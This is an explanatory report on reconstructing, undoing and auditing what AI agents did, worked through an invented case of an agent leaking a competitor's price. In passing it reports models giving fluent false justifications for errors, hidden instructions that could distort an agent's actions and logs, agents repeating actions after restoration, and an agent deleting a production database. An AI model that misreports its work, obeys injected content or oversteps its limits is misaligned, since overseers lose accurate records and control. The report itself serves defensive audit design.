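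The company could also ask a model afterwards why the agent quoted £42, but the answer would be new text, not a record of the earlier run. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three older models to explain 20 wrong actions by another system. The models gave fluent justifications for 16, 16 and 19 of them, for example by describing the errors as caution about costs.

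It is more useful to ask the agent for an explanation that the company can test. If the agent answers, "I would have quoted £48 if the note had named Kestrel", the company can add the name and run the step again to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often. However, prompting models to give a rationale first produced edits that looked more sensible to people but changed the decision less often.

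### What did people rely on?

Suppose the draft email had appeared on Alice's screen before it was sent, and she had clicked "approve". The log would show both events but, like a formal grant, would not show whether she read the draft or compared the price with the list. Nor does the log show whether Bob relied on the agent's report that the billing query was settled. He closed the query soon after the report, but he may have checked the invoice himself.

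Reliance means the same thing for people as for agents. Alice relied on the draft if she would have decided differently without it. Nobody can return her to her state of mind at 09:02 and rerun the decision without the draft, so the best evidence comes from experiments that show many people outputs the researchers know are wrong.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%. In a log, all of these ratings would look like a qualified person's considered decisions.

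A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Some doctors were tired of alerts, but many alerts were irrelevant to the patient and the doctors were right to dismiss them. Similarly, if Alice approves 99% of the agent's emails, she may be approving without reading, or the agent may be very good. To tell which, the company needs to know how often she approves bad emails.

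Other records can say more about a single approval:

| Extra record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | Alice changed a particular passage | She checked the passages she left alone |
| Time spent | She had too little time to read the email | She was reading during a long interval |
| Sources opened | The price list was on her screen | She compared the prices |
| Reasons given | The basis she stated | That this was her real basis |
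| Her own answer, entered before she saw the agent's | Whether she changed her answer after seeing it | Whether she had a good reason to change it |

The time someone spent on a review is most useful as evidence when it is very short. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word email takes 30 seconds to read, so if Alice approved it two seconds after it first appeared, she cannot have read it all. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported from internal documents that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. An average that low is hard to reconcile with individual review, but it does not show that any particular refusal was wrong.

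A stated reason has the same weakness as an agent's citation, because Alice may write it after she has decided or let the agent write it for her. The reason is more convincing if it contains a detail she could have found only by checking. For example, "Price matches row 14 of the list" is better evidence than "looks fine", and the company can verify it.

Recording the person's own answer first comes closest to a replay. If Alice had to enter Harrow's price before seeing the draft, and she entered £48 but then approved £42, the company would know that she had the right figure and either missed the difference or deferred to the agent. This step can also change how people decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's suggestion, including one that asked for their own decision first. In an experiment with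 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation did, but people liked them less.

People can adapt to most of these measures. If Alice knows that the company records her time, she can leave the draft open while she does something else. Catching errors that the company has planted is harder to fake. Suppose that over several months the company gives her 20 drafts with a wrong price, stops them from being sent, and finds that she approves 15. This would show that her approval of the Harrow email was weak evidence that anyone had checked the price, though it would not prove that she failed to read the email.

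## Can a record support undoing what an agent did?

Even after the company has established who authorised the Harrow email and where the price came from, Kestrel's price is still in Harrow's inbox and Harrow's discount is still wrong. The company can restore something to exactly how it was. If that is impossible, it can compensate by taking a further action to make up for the effect, such as refunding a payment. It may also need to repair the harm to people, who will have their own views on what would put things right.

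Knowing what an agent did is not enough to undo it. A complete copy of an email, for example, doesn't let anyone unsend it. Nor is that knowledge always necessary. A company could restore last night's backup of its customer database without knowing what the agent did, though it would lose everybody's edits since then. *POLAR* (2026) gives a definition from classical AI planning, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions leads back to the state before it. A record can help someone find such a sequence if one exists.

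### What an undo needs

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the full previous state, whoever performs the undo must already have the power to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the others.

In the Harrow case, suppose the agent raised the discount from 10% to 15% at 09:02. At 10:00 the billing software sent Harrow an invoice for £4,080, which would have been £4,320 at the old rate. At 11:00 Bob changed the discount to 12%. The company discovered the agent's change the next day.

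| What the undo needs | In the Harrow case | What an ordinary trace lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The value before the change | 10% | By default, both the old and new values. With content capture on, it has the old value only if a tool returned it |
| An inverse operation | Writing 10% back to the same field | Which tool reverses the change, and what inputs that tool needs |
| The order of later changes | Bob's edit at 11:00 | Edits that people make outside the agent's run |
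| Work that depended on the result | The invoice | Any link from the agent's run to software that later read the discount |
| Current authority to reverse it | Permission to change Harrow's discount today | Who holds that permission now |

To undo an agent's action, a company needs certain details, some of which it has to save when the agent acts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls these details "handles". A booking reference is an example, because nobody can cancel a booking without identifying it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback, and fewer still can undo an effect on an outside system.

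Fernandez argues that software should work out authority afresh for each action, and this applies to an undo as well (the last row of the table). Alice may have been entitled to change the discount on the day of the run but have since moved to another account. Permission to make a change also does not necessarily include permission to reverse someone else's.

### Bob's later edit

If the company simply writes 10% back, it will erase Bob's 12%. It could instead use a conditional update, which changes the discount only if the agent's value is still there:

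```
UPDATE customers SET discount = 10
WHERE name = 'Harrow' AND discount = 15
```

Because Bob has changed the figure, this command matches no rows and leaves his edit in place. Waghmare and Sufi tested conditional updates in SQLite, a small database program. The updates restored the old value if nobody had changed the row since, and kept the later value if someone had.

They found the same problem with files. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out. These were small synthetic tests, and nobody edited the files during the undo.

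A conditional update can also go wrong. If Bob had changed 15% to 12% and then back because he decided 15% was right, the command would overwrite his decision. A version number that increases with every edit would prevent this.

Neither method can establish what the discount should be now. Bob may have agreed 12% with Harrow, in which case it should stay. Or he may have seen 15% and taken three points off, in which case he would have arrived at 7% if the agent had never acted. A log of values shows the same change from 15% to 12% either way, so the company would have to ask Bob.

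Correcting the discount does not correct the invoice either. The company could bill Harrow for the missing £240 or absorb the loss, but it first has to find the invoice, which requires a record of what the billing software read and when.

### Logs, checkpoints and sagas

Databases have had ways to undo unfinished work for decades. They group changes into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. In write-ahead logging, the database saves a description of each change before the change reaches the stored data. ARIES, a recovery method that Mohan and colleagues published in 1992, works this way. An invented log of the discount change might read:

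```
1  begin   T7
2  update  T7  harrow.discount  old: 10  new: 15
3  commit  T7
```

If the machine fails after line 2, the database finds no commit and puts 10 back. If it fails after line 3, the database makes sure the stored value is 15. The database also periodically saves checkpoints so that it doesn't have to read the log from the beginning after a failure. But in agent software, "checkpoint" usually means a saved state the agent can return to.

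A write-ahead log contains the old value, but the database's automatic undo covers only unfinished transactions. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the agent's tool committed each update before it returned, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse. The company would have the same problem the day after the Harrow run, though it might still find the old value in the log if the database had not yet discarded that part.

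Sagas are for tasks that take too long for one transaction. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed them in 1987. A saga divides the task into smaller transactions, T₁, T₂ and so on, and gives each one a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, so it should cancel the hotel and the flight. The traveller may still owe a cancellation fee, so a saga does not always return everything to how it was.

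If the Harrow run had been a saga, its compensating steps would have been to follow the email with a correction and restore the old discount. But a saga starts to compensate when a step fails, and every step in the Harrow run succeeded, so someone would have had to notice the mistake and start the compensation.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint plus a compensating action for each outside effect since that checkpoint. Rollback is therefore possible only if the tools offer such actions.

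### How well can agents undo their own work?

The best results come from settings where the software controls everything the agent can change. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong, and the software restores that checkpoint's context and files and adds the note. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

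Restoring only half the state lost most or all of this gain. The success rate was 65.9% when the software rewound the agent's files but not its context, and 43.9% when it rewound the context but not the files, which is worse than not rewinding. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that the parts have to match because, after a rollback of the files alone, a running program still holds file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Their system saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It took about 11 milliseconds to save and about 2 to restore, whereas two existing systems took 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore. Time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to frequent checkpoints inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the agent.

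An automatic checker told AgentRewind's agent which requirement it had failed, and the company would not have that help. AgentRewind also can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) says that software can always roll back an agent's context by truncating it, but can only partly roll back changes to the outside world.

For outside effects, Perera and colleagues built a version of the saga that does not need the agent's steps specified in advance. Their software, RAC, logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. It takes the compensating tool from the developer's settings or the tool's description, or uses a language model to find one.

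In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people and, when the third booking failed, cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the steps and their compensations beforehand, succeeded in one, and ordinary agents succeeded in none. RAC took 74 seconds and SagaLLM took 173, but RAC used about twice as many tokens. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could test it.

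RAC also has a weakness that matters for the Harrow case. If it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects, so a mail tool with no "unsend" could count as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown tool as irreversible. They drafted labels for 536 real tools and marked 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. These labels are only a rough guide. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with 75, and usually judged the other tools harder to undo than labelled.

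### Does it help to tell the agent what went wrong?

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) come closest to testing whether knowing about an error is enough to fix it. They collected 129 errors that agents made in simulated tasks, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. They then restored the state just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, with different amounts of help. A complete recovery meant correcting the error, leaving protected data intact and finishing the task. In tasks with a user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

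| Help given | Runs that corrected the error, all models | Complete recoveries, all models | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| The location of the wrong action | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| A repair plan | 11% | 5% | 27% |

An investigator with a good trace could often locate the error, but giving models that location made almost no difference for most of them. The repair plan also included what the action had changed and, where the researchers had found one, a tested way to undo it. The location did help GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the models, in the customer-service tasks, where its complete recoveries rose from 21% to 29%. It attempted only 75 of the 129 errors, so its overall figures are not directly comparable with those of most other models.

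Before testing the models, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 errors and proved that 15 could not be fixed with the available tools. Whether the other 57 could be fixed remained unknown. In a separate analysis of 30 runs, they could identify the exact moment at which repair became impossible in nine cases, and each time it was the wrong action itself. A better investigation afterwards would not help with errors like these. The company would have had to save the old value first or prevent the action.

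Recovery also took many agent calls. On errors with a known fix, and with a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls per complete recovery and Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, counting failed attempts. Completing the task also didn't guarantee that the original error had been undone. In one of the test environments, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

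### When restoring an agent makes things worse

If the company restores the agent to its state just before it sent the Harrow email, the agent will have no record of sending it and may write and send another. Mail and payment services often guard against repeats with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a request it has already handled. This works only if the repeated request carries the same key, and a language model may generate a new one.

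In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used simulated services to test whether a restored coding agent would repeat an outside action. The restored agent did so in all 10 trials, while an agent that had not been restored did so in none of its 10 trials. They also found reports of problems with repeated or leftover effects in 12 widely used agent frameworks and tools.

Restoring an earlier state can also revive a permission that was already used or withdrawn. If Alice had approved one email with a single-use token, the restored agent would hold that token again. In the experiment, a server that checked only the token's signature accepted a used token in both attempts, while a server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. Likewise, if the company restored the authorisation server from a 09:00 backup, a grant that Bob withdrew at 09:01 could become valid again.

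The record of what the agent did to outside systems, and of which permissions were used or withdrawn, must therefore survive the rollback. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping such a log between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call matched an earlier one, the software would return the saved result without repeating the action. If the call differed in substance, for example in its recipient, the software would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. They have not yet built or tested this, and the model could match calls incorrectly.

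An agent can repeat an action even when nothing is being restored, if the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a service complete a change and then dropping its reply. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without this fault. With it, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simple retries produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials. For two commercial models, the recovery rate was 97% when all services recognised repeated requests, compared with 33% when only some did. The services recognised repeats using keys derived from the contents of each request, so they would not detect a repeated email that the agent had reworded.

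Checking the current state before retrying helped less when the fault occurred halfway through a change, rescuing one of four workflows. In another, a leftover lock file blocked further work and the agent had no suitable way to remove it. Sah and colleagues conclude that "observability is insufficient without admissible repair actions".

### The email and the people it affected

The company can follow the Harrow email with a correction that gives the right price and asks the buyer to delete the first message, but it can't make the buyer forget Kestrel's price. If the original email did not name Kestrel, explaining in the correction how the mistake happened could disclose more than the email did.

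Kestrel needs something different from a correction to Harrow, but the trace may not identify Kestrel as an affected party, because Kestrel neither used the agent nor received the email. To know whom to contact, the company needs a record that the £42 in the message was Kestrel's price. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 695 reported incidents and found cases in which harm reached people who had never used the agent. They argue that what people can stop or undo depends heavily on how much an agent does before a human is next involved. For example, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in 2025, the company's founder learned of it only afterwards.

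People also disagree about what makes a good repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans for harm caused by agents. Raters tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scenarios were fictional, and the raters were not the people harmed. Kestrel might care less about a quick apology than about an assurance that the agent can no longer open its prices, so the company would have to ask Kestrel.

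## How far can the record itself be trusted, and what if parts are missing?

Kestrel may not accept the company's log as evidence, because the company's staff could have edited it before handing it over. Few agent systems can show that their logs weren't edited. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues compared in *Auditable Agents*, only two protected their records against undetected changes, and Wang and colleagues found that the works they surveyed rarely reported such protection.

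A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes. It can't prevent those changes or make the original entries true.

### Hash chains, signatures and anchors

Changing one character of a text changes its hash, or fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. If H is the function that computes hashes, a hash chain applies it to each entry e(i) together with the hash before it:

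h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

The starting value h(0) is fixed in advance, and every later hash depends on all the entries up to that point. Here is an invented log of the Harrow run, with the hashes shortened:

```
1  read_file      harrow_contract            h(1) = 4c1e
2  read_file      price_list                 h(2) = 9a07
3  update_record  harrow.discount 10 -> 15   h(3) = e3b2
4  send_email     buyer at Harrow            h(4) = 51fd
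```

Suppose an employee changes `price_list` in entry 2 to `harrow_invoice`. Anyone who recomputes the chain will get a value other than 9a07, so the log fails the check. It also fails if the employee deletes entry 2 or swaps it with entry 3.

However, H is public, so a more careful employee could recompute h(2), h(3) and h(4) after the edit and store the new values, and the log would pass. Hiding the email is even easier, because entries 1 to 3 are a valid chain without entry 4.

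Digital signatures deal with the first of these problems. The recording software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the private key can't produce valid signatures for the recomputed hashes. But if entry 4 is deleted, the first three signatures remain valid. In a short test of a signed log, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) detected changes to fields such as the time and the tool but missed the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Whoever holds the private key can also rewrite the whole log and sign it again.

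A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four entries:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the log contained entry 4, the company gives Kestrel the entry along with c and H(a, b). Kestrel hashes the entry to get d and computes the root from these values, without reading the other three entries. In a log of a million entries, this kind of proof needs only about 20 hashes.

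Kestrel still needs a copy of the root that the company could not have changed. The company can provide one by anchoring, which means placing the root or the latest chain hash outside its control. It could use a timestamping service, a public blockchain or a transparency log (a public list that accepts additions but not changes). *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that only an outside anchor can reveal that a privileged insider has rewritten the entire log. An anchor can also expose a company that keeps two valid versions of its log and shows them to different people.

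| Change to the four-entry log | Hash chain | Signed hash chain | Merkle root kept with the log | Root or last hash anchored outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete entry 2, leaving the stored hashes | Detected | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute the hashes | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Delete entry 4, leaving the other stored hashes | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
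| Delete entry 4 and recompute the root | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Rewrite the log with the signing key | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Never record the email | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Record a false recipient from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last column assumes that the company anchored the log after entry 4. If it anchors once an hour, an employee who acts before the next anchor can still remove the email.

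Hashes can't help with the last two rows, because they protect whatever the recording software wrote. If that software had recorded Alice as the email's recipient, the false entry would have passed every check.

### Entries can disappear without an attacker

A crash can also cut off the end of a log. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that decides whether each tool call may run and adds the decision to a hash chain. The programs that requested decisions kept their own lists of the answers.

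In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, the crashes erased the entries for seven decisions that the requesting programs had already received, at least one per run. Every chain still passed verification, and only the comparison with the separate lists revealed the loss.

By default, the service saves each decision to disk before answering, and refuses to answer if it can't. With this setting, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs, which covered 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. Saving first limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, the service typically handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. That should be plenty for one office assistant, but perhaps not for a company with thousands of agents.

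The chain also contained 4,548 decisions that arrived after the two-second limit, when a client would have stopped waiting, and another 287 that never arrived. A strict client would have refused to run the calls awaiting those decisions. An entry permitting the Harrow email would therefore not prove that the agent sent it, and the company would also need the mail server's delivery log.

Some tools may continue without a decision when the service is down. In that case, Shaw's client writes a "gap marker" to a local file before the call runs. An investigator then knows that a call ran without a recorded decision, which is more useful than an unexplained gap in the record.

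### Who writes the record?

A signature identifies the key that signed an entry, so its value as evidence depends on who controls that key and what they could know.

| Who writes the record | What they can record directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The action it proposed and the reason it gave | A mistake or hidden instructions can affect the record as well as the action |
| The company that runs the agent | Settings, approvals and activity on its own systems | It has an interest in the outcome and can often change the log |
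| A gateway | Each tool call that passes through it, and its own decision | It has no record of calls that go around it |
| The service acted upon | The request it received and what it did | It may know nothing about the earlier steps |

An agent's own log is least reliable in the cases that matter most. If a hidden line in the price list caused the Harrow email, the same line could also have made the agent log a different recipient. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture, therefore assigns logging to separate recorders that the content they record cannot influence. They cover model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegations. Each recorder numbers its entries, so an investigator who finds entries 1, 2 and 4 knows that entry 3 is missing. But an action that took a route without a recorder leaves no gap in the numbers.

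*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead proposes that the service an agent acts on sign a receipt. For the Harrow email, the mail service would sign a statement of what it received and did, and this receipt would go into a public Merkle log. The agent's operator could not forge the receipt without the service's key. But an empty log could mean either that the agent did nothing or that it acted somewhere that issues no receipts. The paper has not solved this problem, though it sketches a remedy in which chosen services issue regular "heartbeat" receipts, so that a missing one signals a problem. The log's operator can also withhold a receipt when someone asks for it, and a dishonest service could sign a false one.

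These weaknesses are why it helps to compare records from different sources. If the gateway and the mail server each lose the record of one email in 100, and their failures are independent, both will lose the record of the same email only once in 10,000 on average. Someone who wanted to hide an email would also have to change both logs so that they still matched.

The benefit disappears if the records share a source or an administrator. If the gateway copies the recipient from the agent's description, a match between their logs is no evidence that the recipient is right. If one employee can edit both the gateway's log and the mail server's, a match does little to rule out tampering. The copy in Harrow's inbox would be more persuasive to Kestrel because the company can't change it.

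### What the measured systems show

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call before it runs. The gateway extracts the text in the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns of dangerous content and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. The gateway signs a record of each decision and links the records in a hash chain.

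*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, uses Aegis as evidence that such controls are practical. Two of Aegis's three developers co-wrote the paper. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers had chosen. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database queries that resembled a known attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call that takes a second or more.

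These results concern blocking and speed. Yuan and colleagues did not report a test in which someone tampered with the records. They also assume that the gateway and the software that sends it calls can be trusted, and they exclude calls that bypass that software. Aegis might well have allowed the Harrow email, because £42 is not covered by its leak patterns for large transfers to outside addresses and items such as card numbers.

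*Auditable Agents* places Aegis's records at the top of a four-level integrity scale, which runs from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures. The scale has no level for anchoring, so a log could get the top rating even if the company held the keys and could rewrite it.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recording system against tampering. The system records the proposed action, policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent consulted, the version of the agent's code and the delegation behind the action. It links the entries in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees and anchors the roots on a public blockchain.

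The researchers edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected 90% of the edits and deletions. It missed those at the last position because each entry stored only the hash of the one before, so nothing checked the final entry. With Merkle trees, the system detected all of these changes. Detecting a second, internally consistent version of the log required anchoring.

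The 90% figure applies only to an attacker who doesn't recompute the later hashes. Recomputing them would have got the attacker past the bare chain at every position. The perfect score with Merkle trees also depends on the attacker being unable to replace the stored hashes.

The full system added about 48 microseconds per event at the median and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log. Anchoring costs depend on the network and on how often the company anchors. The table shows the estimated cost for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second:

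| Events between anchors | Time before an event is anchored, at most | Ethereum's main network | A cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and converted it to dollars using assumed fees. Most of their agent activity was synthetic, but 38 events came from five real coding runs.

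The detailed entries also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the searches, so searches will probably be less accurate when an investigator faces an unfamiliar incident.

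Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. If an action bypasses the recorder, or an intruder suppresses an event before the recorder seals its group, the log will not reveal it. After an intruder takes over the whole machine, new entries may be false. A blockchain anchor also helps little if the company loses the entries, because nobody can recover their contents from a root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes a similar design, likewise treats anchoring as an addition to ordinary logging.

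*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes audit trails that protect a different part of the history, mainly a model's training, evaluation and release, along with the human approvals and exceptions at each stage. In the Harrow case, such a trail could establish which model and instructions were in use that morning and who had approved them, but it would not normally contain the agent's individual tool calls.

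The trail can also link records across organisations. The firm that supplies the model could publish a signed reference to an approval, with a hash and a short summary, while keeping the full document private. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version with a hash-chained log. They call its overhead modest but give no measurements. They write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short, but with a bare chain this also requires a copy of its last hash or its expected length, as the four-entry example shows.

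### When only the text survives

An investigator may have no log. Suppose one agent summarised Harrow's contract, another described the billing query, and a third combined their work into an email. Someone then pasted the text into a mail program, which kept no record of the agents. If the email case with the lost server log is a guide, the investigator should treat many questions as undecidable, but the text may still contain evidence of who wrote it.

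Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method called implicit execution tracing. It has to be in place before the agents write anything:

1. Each agent gets its own secret key, and an auditor keeps a list of the keys.
2. Whenever the agent's model is about to choose a token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less.
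3. The auditor later calculates a score xⱼ(a) for how well token j fits agent a's key.
4. Software averages these scores over a moving window of 64 tokens and looks for points where the best-fitting agent changes.

For a window that starts at token t, the average is:

f(t, a) = (1/64) × (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊₆₃(a))

Over many tokens, the scores average slightly above zero with the right key, whereas the positive and negative scores roughly cancel out with the wrong one. A single token provides almost no evidence, so the method should work better on a long passage than on a single sentence with a price in it.

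In tests with teams of four to six agents, the marking method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two earlier marking methods attributed 74.4% to 84.2% correctly, and general-purpose language models working only from the text got less than a third right. The marks had no significant effect on the model's accuracy on two small sets of maths problems.

A second experiment gave much lower figures because its task was harder. The researchers removed the agents' names from records of failed tasks and asked a language model which agent had caused each failure. The model named the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with implicit execution tracing, depending on the procedure, and in 0% to 4.2% without it. However, the stripped records called every agent "Agent", so without tracing the model had almost no chance of giving the right name. Even when the records were intact, the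 model was right in only 33% to 54% of cases with tracing.

The method might therefore identify the agent that wrote the sentence containing £42, but a 24.5% success rate is far too low for assigning blame. That agent may also have copied the price from another agent's summary.

Rewriting the text weakens the marks. Translating it into Chinese and back and replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text each reduced token accuracy by more than five percentage points. The researchers did not test deliberate removal or forgery, and they assume that every agent cooperates. The company also needs access to the model's token scores, which the model's host may not provide.

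Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents* that this kind of recovery can't repair an altered record or check whether an action followed policy. Marks in text also don't help with an action that leaves little text, such as the change to Harrow's discount.

### Deleting content without breaking the log

A log that nobody can alter undetected is a problem when someone has a good reason to delete part of it. Kestrel may want its price removed from the company's records, and an employee may ask the company to erase personal details. Deleting entry 4 from a hash chain leaves the log too short, and editing an earlier entry makes the log fail verification. The law also requires some records to be kept for a set period.

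A common answer is to keep the sensitive content out of the chain. The company encrypts the email and stores it separately, and entry 4 contains only a hash of its text. The company can then delete the email without changing the entry. *aiAuthZ* similarly clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, and it records each deletion in the chain. An investigator can still verify the sequence of decisions and tell a planned deletion from a suspicious gap.

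After the deletion, the log alone can't show whether the email quoted Kestrel's price. But if Harrow still has its copy, the company can hash that text and compare the result with entry 4. A match would confirm that the recording software had hashed the same text. The company could also add a label such as "contains confidential price" before deleting the text, though an investigator would have to trust whoever assigned the label.

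A plain hash may not hide short or predictable content. There are only 100,000 prices from £0.01 to £1,000.00, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. A commitment prevents this by adding a long random value r:

c = H(r, price)

The company stores c in the log and keeps r secret. To prove the price later, it reveals both the price and r. If it deletes every copy of r, nobody can work out the price from c by guessing. Agent Flight Recorder hashes the plain content of an entry, so someone could guess a value like the price if the rest of the entry is predictable.

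Selective disclosure lets an investigator read some entries but not others. In Agent Flight Recorder, each group of entries t has a key Kₜ, and each entry i in the group has its own key, which the software derives from Kₜ:

Kₜ = HKDF(master secret, t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving one key from another, and nobody can feasibly run it backwards. The company could give Kestrel's auditor the key for the email and a Merkle proof that the email belongs to the anchored log. The auditor could not use that key to read the other entries.

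This protection depends on cooperation, because if a court ordered the company to hand over Kₜ, the recipient could read every entry in the group. The design also complicates deletion, because the company can use Kₜ to derive a deleted entry key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that erasing an entry requires destroying or replacing Kₜ. But under their formula, the company could derive Kₜ again from the master secret, so it would also have to re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep and then replace the master secret.

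Losing a key by accident has the same effect as deleting it on purpose. *Notarized Agents* warns that if the owner of the receipts loses the private key, nobody can decrypt past receipts. A backup of the key would prevent this, but the company would then have to destroy the backup too to erase anything permanently.

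## How is reconstructability measured, and how do present systems score?

Anchors and well-kept keys protect a log, but they can't add a field that the software never recorded. Researchers have proposed several ways to score a record so that a company can find such gaps before a customer complains. Some scores count actions or fields, and others count the rules or questions that the record is enough to settle, so the same log can score well on one measure and badly on another.

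### Five dimensions and a ten-action log

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an auditor needs to reach. That verdict covers the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each dimension is a quality of the record that one part of the verdict depends on.

| Dimension | Question | Main metrics |
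|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Coverage: share of relevant actions in the record. Fidelity: share of the necessary fields kept for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions that the record traces all the way back to whoever started them |
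| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The four-level scale that runs from no protection to signatures |

In an invented, longer version of the Harrow run, only Alice makes a request, and the agent's work involves ten relevant actions. A policy check blocks the first email, so the agent writes another, gets Alice's approval and passes the draft to a mail assistant. Suppose an investigator needs four fields to reconstruct an action: the operation, its target, its content and its outcome.

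| | Action | Phase | Fields in the log | Who the log holds responsible |
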